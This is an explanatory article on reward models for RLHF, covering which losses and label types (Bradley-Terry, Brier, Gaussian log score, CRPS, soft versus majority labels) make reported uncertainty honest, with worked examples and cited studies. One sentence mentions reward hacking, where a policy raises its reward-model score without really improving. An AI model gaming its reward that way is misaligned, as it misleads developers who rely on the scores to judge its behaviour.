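# Which training objectives make a reward model's reported uncertainty honest

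## What a reward model is and what its uncertainty can mean

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number that estimates how good people would judge the response to be. Developers of large language models train it on human or AI judgements of sample responses, then use it in place of the judges, who are too slow and expensive to read everything a language model writes. The policy is the language model that developers train or select to score well under the reward model. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

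Many reward models now report how uncertain each score is. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating this uncertainty, lists the uses developers have found for it: lowering the reward of responses with uncertain scores while the policy trains, dropping those responses altogether, and choosing which new responses to send to human raters. These uses depend on the number measuring what developers think it measures, but "uncertainty" can mean at least three things in this literature.

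### From judgements to scores, and from scores to a policy

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, describe the standard sequence in which a language model is pre-trained on a very large body of text, then fine-tuned on expert responses, then trained on preferences. The preference labels come in two forms. A comparison records which of two responses to the same prompt a rater prefers. A rating is a numerical or graded label for a single response, such as a mark from 1 to 5. According to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers commonly train on comparisons, and even when raters mark how strongly they prefer one response, developers often reduce the mark to a win or loss before training.

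Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected both ratings and preferences for the same responses. Annotators, generally three to five per task, rated each of two responses on a five-point scale, then chose among six degrees of preference, with no option for a tie. Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases.

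Training on ratings is ordinary regression. Wang and colleagues add one layer to a language model. The layer turns the model's internal representation of the end of the response into a number, and training minimises the squared difference between that number and the rating.

For comparisons the standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model. It concerns the preference probability, which is the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers response A to response B, and sets it to the sigmoid of the difference between the two scores:

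P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Zeng and colleagues derive this from an older theory of choice, in which a rater perceives each response's score plus random noise and picks the response with the higher total. If the noise terms are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the chance that the rater picks A is exactly the sigmoid above. The noise has the same spread for every response, so the formula cannot represent one response dividing raters more than another.

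The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

A score difference of about 0.85 in A's favor, for instance, corresponds to a 0.7 probability that the rater prefers A. The loss is 0.36 if the rater prefers A and 1.20 if the rater prefers B. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average loss over all comparisons. The loss depends only on score differences, so scores of 2 and 1.15 fit the labels exactly as well as scores of 102 and 101.15. For this reason, a single Bradley-Terry score has no meaning as a probability, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out.

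Once the reward model exists, developers can use it in two ways. The simpler is best-of-N sampling: the language model writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The other is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, write the usual objective as the average score minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference model, usually the one it started from. The policy that maximises this objective gives each response a probability proportional to

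π₀(response) × e^(r(response)/β)

where π₀ is the reference model. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves this policy unchanged, but stretching the scores does not: doubling them all has the same effect as halving β. Errors in the scores matter more the harder the policy optimises against them, and a policy can end up raising its score without becoming better, which is known as reward hacking.

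### Seven of ten raters

Suppose ten raters compare responses A and B to the same prompt, and seven prefer A.

The most direct kind of uncertainty is about how the next rater will choose. The preference probability describes this uncertainty, and the panel's vote suggests a value of about 0.7. This estimate is rough because the panel has only ten people. If 70% of all possible raters prefer A, the share in a panel of ten will typically be off by about 14 percentage points, and the share in a panel of a thousand by about 1.5. A larger panel would make the estimate more precise, but a minority of raters would still disagree. This rater disagreement is variation in the labels that would remain however much data the model had, and statisticians call it aleatoric uncertainty.

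Disagreement of this kind is common in preference data. In the raw comparisons that Wang and colleagues collected, agreement between annotators was only 0.489 on a version of Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It rose to 0.878 after they discarded outlying annotations and disputed pairs, so training a reward model on the cleaned data leaves out much of the original disagreement. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) keeps the disagreement in four public datasets with several annotations per comparison by training on soft labels, which give the fraction of raters who preferred the first response. The soft label for A against B is 0.7, whereas a majority vote would make it 1.

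The spread of raters' scores for one response is different from the preference probability, which describes a pair of responses. Suppose the same ten people rate the responses from 1 to 5, and all ten give B a 3. If seven give A a 5 and three give it a 1, seven raters put A above B, and the standard deviation of A's ratings is 1.8 because people either love or hate it. If the seven give A a 4 and the three give it a 2, the vote is still seven to three, but the standard deviation is only 0.9.

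Some reward models report uncertainty through an extra output that gives the variance of the score. RewardUQ describes the statistical assumptions behind models with and without this output. Under the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, each response has one fixed reward, and the only randomness is in the rater's choice between two responses. The alternative draws each response's reward from a normal distribution with its own mean and variance before the rater chooses, and larger variances move the preference probability closer to one half. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) tested both designs on two datasets with several annotators per pair. Models with a single score gave similar rewards whether annotators had agreed on a pair or split over it, while models that output a mean and a variance could identify the pairs that divided annotators.

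The last quantity is the model's ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data and would shrink with more of it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may assign even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

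Now take another pair, C and D, on a subject that the reward model's training data never touched. The model answers 0.7 here as well. For A and B, let it have seen so many similar pairs that its data leave almost no doubt that the share is near 0.7. For C and D the share could be nearly anything, and 0.7 is merely the average over the possibilities. The difference shows in the variance of the label, counted as 1 if a rater prefers the first response and 0 otherwise. If p is the unknown preference probability, that variance has two parts:

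variance of the label = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The average of p(1 − p) is the part due to rater disagreement, and the variance of p is the part due to the model's uncertainty about p. The table gives both parts for A and B and for two versions of C and D.

| Pair | What the data support about p | Reported probability | Variance of the label | Due to rater disagreement | Due to ignorance |
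|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | p is 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
| C and D, partial ignorance | p is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 1 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| C and D, all raters would agree | p is 1 with probability 0.7, otherwise 0 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

The last row fits a question with a checkable answer, where every competent rater would choose the same response but the model cannot identify that response. The reported probability is the same in all three rows, so nobody can recover the last two columns from it. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), which trains language models to predict how human preferences divide, makes the same point about its own judges. Their stated confidence describes disagreement among people, and describing ignorance may require a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over the predicted probability itself.

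Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant when someone must decide at once. A developer who has to pick one response from each pair will take A and C either way. The source matters once the developer can wait, ask, or spend money on labels. More raters for A and B would mostly confirm what the model already reports, while a few raters for C and D could overturn it. Hahami and colleagues want the variance so they can lower the reward where the model may be wrong, and they say it helps only if it tracks epistemic uncertainty. In their view, a Bradley-Terry model with a single score provides no uncertainty at all, by which they mean uncertainty about the score. The 0.7 that the model reported concerns the choice.

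Whether uncertainty is irreducible also depends on what the model receives as input. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap on one feature but separate cleanly once a second is added. Similarly, if the three raters who preferred B were the only programmers on the panel and had spotted a bug in A, a model that knew each rater's profession could predict their votes. The disagreement would have seemed irreducible only because the model lacked that information.

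### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A reward model is calibrated on comparisons if, among all the pairs to which it gives a preference probability of 0.7, raters prefer the first response 70% of the time, and likewise for every other value. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts predictions into bins, takes the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions. Here is a made-up test on 100 comparisons, with the response that the model favours always listed first:

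| Number of pairs | Average prediction | Favoured response won | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.55 | 27 of 50 (0.54) | 0.01 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 18 of 30 (0.60) | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 15 of 20 (0.75) | 0.15 |

The expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.065. This model is overconfident, and its overconfidence increases with its confidence. *RewardUQ* found errors below 0.1 for several uncertainty methods on reward models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, so 0.065 is unremarkable.

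A low expected calibration error can hide errors because each bin pools unlike cases. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from weather forecasting. A forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain on two equally common kinds of day, but it rains on 20% of one kind and 40% of the other. It rains on 30% of the days overall, so the forecast looks perfect even though it is wrong for both kinds. The pairs A–B and C–D would also land in the same bin, so an expected calibration error computed on the reported probabilities cannot distinguish disagreement from ignorance.

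### What makes a report honest

A reported uncertainty is honest if the model minimises its expected loss by reporting what its evidence supports. Honesty in this sense doesn't require intent. Suppose a model's evidence supports a probability of 0.7 that response A is better than response B. If the loss only counts how often the model favours the wrong response, the expected loss is 0.3 whether the model reports 0.7 or 0.99, so training doesn't push the model towards 0.7. Losses that have their minimum at the supported probability are called proper scoring rules.

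That example also shows that honesty differs from accuracy, which is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 a prediction falls. Thies and colleagues measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark with four candidate responses per prompt. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the relationship was imperfect, and it was weakest for mathematics and for instructions with exact constraints. A model's leaderboard position is therefore only weak evidence about its probabilities.

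Calibration on average is closer to honesty, but a model can have either one without the other. Suppose raters prefer the longer response 90% of the time on factual questions and 50% of the time on poems, and the two kinds of prompt are equally common. A reward model that reports 0.7 for the longer response in every pair is perfectly calibrated. But if its inputs and training data allow it to tell questions from poems, its evidence supports 0.9 for questions and 0.5 for poems, so its reports are not honest. A model can also be honest but poorly calibrated if it reports exactly what its training labels support and then meets raters with different tastes.

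Anyone training a reward model must choose a loss and a kind of label, and needs to know which of the three quantities that choice can train the model to report truthfully: the preference probability for a pair, the spread of raters' scores for one response, or the model's uncertainty about its own estimates.

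## Losses that reward a truthful report: proper scoring rules

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the theory of proper scoring rules to 1950, when the weather forecaster Glenn Brier looked for a way to score probability forecasts that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. A scoring rule takes a report (a single probability or a whole distribution) and the actual outcome, and returns a number. For a reward model, the report is its prediction and the outcome is a rater's label.

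The standard definition comes from *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), which treats scores as rewards to maximise. Flipping the sign turns them into losses. Let q be the probability the evidence supports and p the probability the model reports. A loss is proper if, for every q, reporting p = q minimises the expected loss. It is strictly proper if p = q is the only report that does so.

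### Probabilities

Brier's own loss is the squared difference (p − y)², where y is 1 if the rater prefers the first response and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The report affects only the last term, which is zero at p = q and positive everywhere else, so the Brier loss is strictly proper.

The log loss is −log p if the rater prefers the first response and −log(1 − p) otherwise. Its expected value, −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), has derivative (p − q) / (p(1 − p)) with respect to p. The derivative is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the expected loss is again minimized only at p = q. The Bradley-Terry loss is a log loss of this kind.

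The table shows expected losses for a model whose evidence supports a probability of 0.7. The last column shows how often the model favours the wrong response, with a tie counting as half an error.

| Report | Brier loss | Log loss | Absolute error | Wrong favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 |

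Counting wrong favourites is proper but not strictly proper, because every report above 0.5 gets the same expected loss. Absolute error, |p − y|, is not proper at all. Its expected value in this example is 0.7 − 0.4p, which keeps falling until the report reaches 1. Absolute error is simply one minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, and people still use similar losses. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, describe a recent method that trains language models to state their confidence by penalising the absolute difference between that confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy, and they point out that this reward is not proper.

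The difference is easy to see on a graph of expected loss against the true probability q. Any fixed report gives a straight line, because the expected loss is an average over the two outcomes with weights q and 1 − q. Under the Brier loss, the line for a report of 0.7 runs from 0.49 at q = 0 down to 0.09 at q = 1. It touches the curve q(1 − q) at q = 0.7 and lies above it everywhere else. Gneiting and Raftery prove that the tangent lines of every strictly concave curve define a strictly proper loss, and that every regular strictly proper loss arises in this way. Under absolute error, the lowest line is always the one for a report of 0 or 1, and the line for 0.7 matches it only at q = 0.5, where all reports tie.

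There are as many proper losses as there are concave curves, so a developer still has to choose one. Suppose someone acts on a forecast only if the reported probability exceeds some threshold t. If failing to act on an event that happens carries a loss of 1 − t, and acting on one that doesn't happen carries a loss of t, then acting is the better choice exactly when the true probability is above t. Adding up these losses over all thresholds with equal weight gives half the Brier loss. Weighting each threshold by 1/(t(1 − t)) instead gives the log loss, which puts far more weight on thresholds near 0 or 1. Reporting 0.999 when the true probability is 0.99 adds nearly ninety times as much expected log loss as reporting 0.509 when it is 0.5, while the added Brier loss is the same in both cases.

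### Means and variances

Ratings are numbers, so a report about them can describe more than a probability. A loss elicits a quantity, such as the mean, if reporting the true value of that quantity has a lower expected loss than any other report. For ratings with mean μ and variance σ², the expected squared error of a reported score m is

σ² + (m − μ)²

Squared error therefore elicits the mean. The variance adds to the loss but doesn't change the best report. In the earlier example, seven raters in ten marked the response 5 and three marked it 1. If all possible raters divide in the same proportions, a model trained with squared error should report 3.8, which doesn't reveal the split.

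Giving the model a second output, v, for the variance and adding it to the squared error as a penalty does not make the reported variance honest. If the ratings have mean μ and variance σ², and the model predicts a mean of m, the expected loss is σ² + (m − μ)² + v. This is lowest when v is zero, however much the raters disagree, so a model trained this way would report perfect agreement about every response. Statisticians have used a sum of this kind, called the predictive model choice criterion, to compare models, and Gneiting and Raftery show that it is improper.

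No loss elicits the variance alone from single ratings, whatever function of v it uses. Suppose every rating is 0 or 1. Every rater gives response E a 0 and response F a 1, while raters split evenly on response G. The variances are 0, 0 and 0.25. If a loss elicits the variance, reporting 0 must give a lower loss than reporting 0.25 when the rating is 0, or the model would misreport E. The same must hold when the rating is 1, or the model would misreport F. Since every rating of G is 0 or 1, reporting 0 also gives a lower loss for G, although its true variance is 0.25.

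The argument works because an expected loss is an average over outcomes, so a report that is best for two distributions is also best for any mixture of them. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives Osband's general condition that if a loss elicits a quantity, and two distributions have the same value of it, every mixture of them must have that value too. The mean satisfies this condition, but the variance doesn't.

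Asking for the mean and the variance together removes the conflict. E now calls for the report (0, 0) and F for (1, 0), so no single report has to be best for both. If two distributions agree on both the mean and the variance, so does any mixture of them. One loss that elicits the pair is

(m − y)² + (v + m² − y²)²

The first term is lowest when m is the mean rating, and the second is lowest when v + m² is the mean of the squared ratings. The model can meet both conditions at once because it can set v independently of m. This makes v the mean of the squared ratings minus m², which is the variance of the ratings. For response G, m and v + m² are both 0.5, so v is 0.25.

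Frongillo and Kash (2015), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, study how many numbers a model must report before some loss can elicit the quantity of interest. They adapt this measure from Lambert, Pennock and Shoham (2008). The variance requires two numbers, so a developer cannot judge a variance output separately from the score that accompanies it.

There is also a way to get the variance from a single output, if the developer has two independent ratings of the same response. Half the squared difference between them, ½(y₁ − y₂)², equals the variance on average. Squared error elicits averages, so Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Observation Elicitation*, use the loss

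(v − ½(y₁ − y₂)²)²

Two raters disagree about response G half the time. Half the squared difference between their ratings is ½ when they disagree and 0 when they agree, so it averages 0.25. The impossibility argument relies on the loss using only one rating at a time. A loss that uses two can distinguish G from E and F, because two ratings of E or of F always match.

### Losses for spread, quantiles and whole distributions

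The usual loss for a model with a mean and a variance output is the Gaussian log score. It is the negative logarithm of the density that a normal distribution with the reported mean and variance gives to the rating:

½ log(2πv) + (y − m)² / (2v)

The second term makes a small variance expensive when the rating lands far from the mean. The first makes a large variance expensive always. Leaving out a constant, the expected loss is

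½ log v + (σ² + (m − μ)²) / (2v)

which follows from a formula in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024). For any given v the best m is μ, and the best v is then σ².

This derivation does not require the ratings to follow a bell curve. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the Gaussian log score is equivalent to a rule Dawid and Sebastiani introduced in *Coherent dispersion criteria for optimal experimental design* (1999), and that it is proper for every distribution with a positive variance. For the response that seven raters in ten give a 5 and the other three give a 1, a truthful report is a mean of 3.8 and a variance of 3.36, even though no rater gives a mark near 3.8. The exception is when all raters agree. If every rater gives a response a 3, the loss falls without limit as the reported variance approaches zero, so a truthful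 report has no finite loss. Gneiting and Raftery describe a related problem in a 2005 forecasting competition, where the log score encouraged entrants who predicted discrete outcomes with continuous densities to place artificially high density on the possible values.

Underestimating the variance raises the expected loss more than overestimating it by the same factor. If the true variance is 1 and the mean is correct, reporting v instead of the truth adds ½(log v + 1/v − 1) to the expected loss. Reporting 0.25, which is four times too small, adds about 0.81, while reporting 4, which is four times too large, adds about 0.32. The gap grows quickly with the size of the error, so that a variance 100 times too small adds about 47 and one 100 times too large adds about 1.8. When the true variance is uncertain, it is therefore better to report a value that is too high than one that is too low.

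An error in the model's mean also changes the best variance report v, from σ² to σ² + (m − μ)². If raters' marks have a variance of 1 and the model's score is off by one point, the best report is 2, twice the actual variance. A reader who sees only the 2 can't tell whether raters disagreed about the response or the model scored it badly.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) applies to a whole predicted distribution. For each possible threshold x, the prediction implies a probability F(x) that the rating is at or below x, and the rating itself settles whether that was true. The CRPS adds up the Brier losses over all thresholds:

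CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the rating is at or below x and 0 otherwise. Because each Brier loss is lowest at the true probability, the sum is lowest when the whole distribution is right. The CRPS is strictly proper for all distributions with a finite mean. An equivalent formula is E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|, where X and X′ are independent draws from the predicted distribution. The first term alone would favour a prediction concentrated on one value, and the subtracted term offsets this by giving credit for spread.

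Unlike the Gaussian log score, the CRPS is sensitive to the shape of a disagreement. For the response that divides raters between 5 and 1, predicting exactly those shares has an expected CRPS of 0.84, while a normal distribution with the same mean and variance scores about 1.07. The CRPS also reverses the log score's asymmetry between too little and too much spread. When ratings follow a normal distribution of variance 1, reporting a variance of 0.25 adds a penalty of 0.046, and reporting 4 adds twice that, 0.092. A developer who fears overconfidence more than vagueness has a reason to prefer the log score, although its severe penalties also give a few outlying ratings more influence.

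Sometimes a range is enough. The pinball loss elicits a quantile, which is the value that a chosen fraction τ of the ratings fall at or below. For a reported quantile r it is

τ(y − r) if y ≥ r, and (1 − τ)(r − y) if y < r

With τ = 0.9, the loss per point is nine times as large when the report r is too low as when it is too high. Raising r slightly lowers the loss at rate τ for each rating above r and increases it at rate 1 − τ for each rating below, so the total loss is lowest when a fraction τ of the ratings lie below r. Reports for τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.9 together give a range that should contain 80% of ratings, at least when the ratings are continuous. With marks from 1 to 5, the quantiles move in whole steps, so the range may contain a different share.

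At τ = 0.5 the pinball loss is half the absolute error, so absolute error elicits the median. This explains why absolute error failed for probabilities. When 70% of labels are 1 and 30% are 0, the median label is 1, so a model trained on absolute error does best by reporting 1 instead of the probability, 0.7.

The next table applies these losses to the response with seven 5s in ten and three 1s.

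| Loss | What it elicits | Truthful report |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | 3.8 |
| Absolute error | Median | 5 |
| Pinball loss, τ = 0.1 | 10% quantile | 1 |
| Gaussian log score | Mean and variance | 3.8 and 3.36 |
| Squared error on half the squared difference of two ratings | Variance | 3.36 |
| CRPS | Whole distribution | 70% on 5, 30% on 1 |

### What propriety does not promise

Propriety concerns the expected loss over the whole population of prompts, responses and raters. Training minimises the average loss over a finite set of labels, and the two can have very different minima. Suppose a dataset has one label for each of many pairs, and raters prefer the first response with probability 0.7 in every pair. A model large enough to memorise the dataset can report 1 wherever the rater chose the first response and 0 elsewhere. Its Brier loss on the training data is zero, compared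 with 0.21 for the honest report, but its expected loss on labels from new raters is 0.42. The Brier loss is still proper, but the developer needs held-out data to detect the overfitting, and more labels or regularisation to fix it.

The model must also be able to represent the true distribution. Waghmare and Ziegel state that, with a strictly proper loss, the expected loss over all inputs is lowest only for a model that reports the true distribution for almost every input. In the earlier example, raters prefer the longer response 90% of the time on factual questions and 50% of the time on poems. Reporting 0.9 and 0.5 gives an expected Brier loss of 0.17, while reporting 0.7 for both gives 0.21. A model that cannot distinguish questions from poems cannot get below 0.21, whatever loss it is trained with.

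When a reward model can't report the true distribution, different proper losses favor different reports. Suppose the model can report only normal distributions and the ratings are the same seven 5s and three 1s. The best report under the log score has a mean of 3.8 and a standard deviation of 1.83, while the best under the CRPS has a mean of about 4.04 and a standard deviation of about 1.94. More data will not remove this difference, because each report is the best available under its own loss.

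Gneiting and Raftery found the same thing in real forecasts. They took 16,015 predictions of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each made by five runs of a weather model. The runs agreed with each other too closely, since the typical error of their average was 1.55 times their typical spread. They replaced each set of five with a normal distribution around its average, multiplied the spread by a factor, and looked for the factor that gave the best score. The best factor was 1.62 under the CRPS and 2.41 under the log score. Under two improper scores, the predicted density at the observed pressure and the predicted probability of landing within one millibar of it, the best factors were 0.05 and 0.02. These would have made forecasts that were already overconfident at least twenty times narrower. For an imperfect model, the choice among proper losses matters, but much less than whether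 the loss is proper.

Even with enough data and a flexible model, training may fail to find the minimum, a known difficulty with the Gaussian log score. Every loss above also rewards a truthful report of some feature of the labels, not of the model's ignorance about them. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) conclude that no loss seems to provide a comparable incentive to report that ignorance truthfully.

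## Training on comparisons: which labels give truthful preference probabilities

The Bradley-Terry loss is a log loss, so it is strictly proper for the chance that the label favours the first response. Whether that chance equals the preference probability depends on how the developer turns raters' choices into labels.

### Votes, shares and majorities

Take again responses A and B, where seven of ten raters prefer A. Write d for the score difference r(A) − r(B), and y for the label, with 1 meaning A and 0 meaning B. The loss is

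−y log σ(d) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(d))

and its slope with respect to d is σ(d) − y. Averaged over many labels, the slope is zero where σ(d) equals the average label, so that average is what the loss elicits.

| Label for A against B | Best reported probability | Best score difference | Lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote, drawn at random from the ten | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| All ten votes, as separate examples | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
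| Soft label, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Majority label, 1 | 1 | unbounded | 0 |

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) treats soft labels as estimates of the true preference probability. The loss is linear in y, so training on the average vote gives the same loss as averaging the losses for the ten individual votes. With the majority label, the slope of the loss is σ(d) − 1, which is negative for every finite d, so a larger difference always lowers the loss, from 0.36 at d = 0.85 to 0.007 at d = 5 and 0.00005 at d = 10.

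A majority label can be read honestly as the verdict of a panel. Suppose a developer has many similar pairs, 70% of all raters prefer the first response in each, and a new panel judges each pair. The majority will favour the first response 78% of the time with panels of three, 84% with panels of five, and 90% with panels of nine. The model should report the figure for the panel size used, but someone who sees only the scores can't tell what that size was.

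Majority labeling turns preferences of 0.51 and 0.99 into the same hard label, whichever loss is used. The Bradley-Terry loss, which is a log loss, and the Brier score are both lowest when the predicted probability equals the label, so the optimum is 0.51 for a soft label of 0.51 and 1 for a majority label of 1. Hahami and colleagues blame the Bradley-Terry loss for this and recommend the Brier score instead, but changing the loss while keeping majority labels leaves the optimum unchanged.

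Majority labels make sense when dissenting votes are mistakes, as they may well be on questions with a checkable answer. But many disagreements reflect real differences in taste, which a majority vote discards. *Diverging Preferences* examined why raters disagreed in two datasets of real user requests, where 39% and 24% of the pairs had conflicting preferences. More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as the length or complexity of the response, or a prompt that left the task unclear.

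The same work trained two Bradley-Terry models from one 8-billion-parameter language model, the first on majority labels and the second on every rater's vote. It measured the average probability each model gave to the response it favoured on held-out pairs from MultiPref, a dataset with four raters per pair. Where no rater had rejected the majority's choice, the averages were 0.79 with majority labels and 0.67 with individual votes. Where most raters had called a tie, they were 0.66 and 0.58. Training on votes made the model less confident everywhere, even when raters agreed and high confidence was warranted. A model that can only partly distinguish pairs raters agree on from pairs they disagree on will behave this way, and better labels alone don't correct the problem.

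### Overconfidence when each pair has one vote

A model that can memorise single votes will report 0 or 1 for each training pair instead of a probability such as 0.7. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, one vote can therefore push a score difference towards infinity, just as a majority label does.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first response with the second a thousand times, but with the third only once. The thousand comparisons determine the difference between the first two scores quite well. The first response wins the single comparison with the third with probability 0.73. If it wins, the fitted difference between their scores is plus infinity. If it loses, the difference is minus infinity, and a policy trained on these scores will choose the third response. The example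 is meant to explain why earlier work found that a reward model's loss on held-out comparisons can get worse after one pass through the training data.

Real reward models share parameters across pairs, which limits this freedom but doesn't remove it. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features that the language model computes. The Bradley-Terry loss is then ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features. If some set of weights ranks every training pair as its rater did, the data are separable, and multiplying those weights by ten lowers the training loss. A score difference of 1 becomes 10, and the reported probability rises from 0.73 to 0.99995. Every ranking stays the same, so measuring accuracy can't detect the change.

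In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) study this setting when the labels are noisy and the model has more effective parameters than training examples. They prove that gradient descent run to convergence has an unbounded expected log loss on new data, and that its calibration error, here the mean squared gap between the reported and true probabilities, doesn't shrink to zero as the data grow. If training stops at a well-chosen moment, the reported probabilities approach the true ones. The result assumes that a logistic model generated the labels, so it applies better to a linear layer on fixed features than to a fully fine-tuned network. The ideal stopping time depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, but a developer can stop when the log loss on held-out comparisons starts to rise.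 This is a reasonable substitute because log loss is proper.

Early stopping works much like a penalty on large weights. Wu and colleagues show that, for a broad class of problems, each early-stopped solution has a counterpart under a squared penalty. The ratio of their sizes is between 0.585 and 3.415, and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees. For one pair with one vote for A, adding 0.1 × d² to the loss, where d is the score difference, lowers the best report from 1 to 0.76, while adding 0.01 × d² lowers it to 0.94. The vote is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the strength of the penalty. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a prior belief that score differences are small, and checking whether that belief fits the raters requires held-out data.

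Soft labels address the cause more directly, because the loss for a label of 0.7 is lowest at a finite reward difference. They need enough raters, though. When 70% of people prefer A, three raters all agree 37% of the time, which makes the soft label 0 or 1. With ten raters, this happens about 3% of the time.

Under the Brier loss, the optimum for a single vote is still at infinity, but training approaches it more slowly. When the model already gives 0.99 to the rater's choice, the log loss is about fifty times as steep as the Brier loss. Training that stops after a fixed number of steps may therefore end with more moderate scores under the Brier loss. But the Brier loss is also nearly flat when the model is confidently wrong, so it corrects such errors slowly. When the model gives 0.01 to the rater's choice, the log loss is again about fifty times as steep.

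Zhu and colleagues propose a different kind of soft label. After each pass through the data, their method moves the labels towards the model's own predictions. Pairs with many comparisons still settle near their true probabilities, while a pair with a single comparison has little influence. If all scores start out equal, such a pair stays near 0.5. This is a sensible guard against overconfidence, but a reader could easily mistake the 0.5, which reflects missing data, for an even split among raters.

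### What a single score cannot express

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* points out that, even with perfect labels, a model with one score per response can represent disagreement only by moving two scores closer together. Suppose every rater finds two summaries equally good and chooses at random, while for another pair of responses, half the raters strongly prefer the blunt answer and half strongly prefer the gentle one. The preference probability is 0.5 for both pairs, so the best score difference is 0 for both, and the scores cannot show which pair is divisive.

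*Diverging Preferences* measured how often a Bradley-Terry model gives a smaller reward difference to a randomly chosen divisive pair than to a randomly chosen pair from the rest. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Training on every vote instead of the majority label barely changed the scores.

Giving each response a single score also forces preferences to be consistent across pairs. If the model's probability is 0.7 for A over B and 0.7 for B over C, it must be 0.84 for A over C, because the score differences add up. A group of raters may not be consistent in this way. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when all three responses have the same score, which gives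 a wrong probability of 0.5 for every pair even though the loss is proper and the labels are exact.

Three reward models, one for each group, would reproduce these shares. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for the usual case in which nobody knows which rater belongs to which group. It uses an ensemble of reward models whose weights sum to 1. For any pair, the ensemble's prediction is the total weight of the members that score the first response higher. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if this prediction matches the share of raters who prefer the first response. For A and B in the original example, members with a combined weight of 0.7 should rank A above B. The size of the gap between a member's two scores does not affect the prediction.

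A small ensemble of reward models can come close to the true preference shares. If we draw k raters at random and give each a reward model that reproduces their preferences, the expected squared error of the ensemble's share is p(1 − p)/k, where p is the true share. This is at most 1/(4k), so 25 members are enough for an average squared error of 0.01. Halpern and colleagues prove a general bound of this form, in which the number of members is proportional to one over the permitted error. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can find an ensemble with no error unless P = NP, even with a single prompt and exact shares for every pair.

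Their practical method therefore builds the ensemble one member at a time. It trains the first reward model with squared error on soft labels, then trains each later one on the gap between the share of raters who preferred a given response and the current ensemble's prediction. Each member makes an all-or-nothing choice between responses, which has no useful gradient, so the method uses the sigmoid of the score difference instead during training. After adding each member, it recalculates all the weights.

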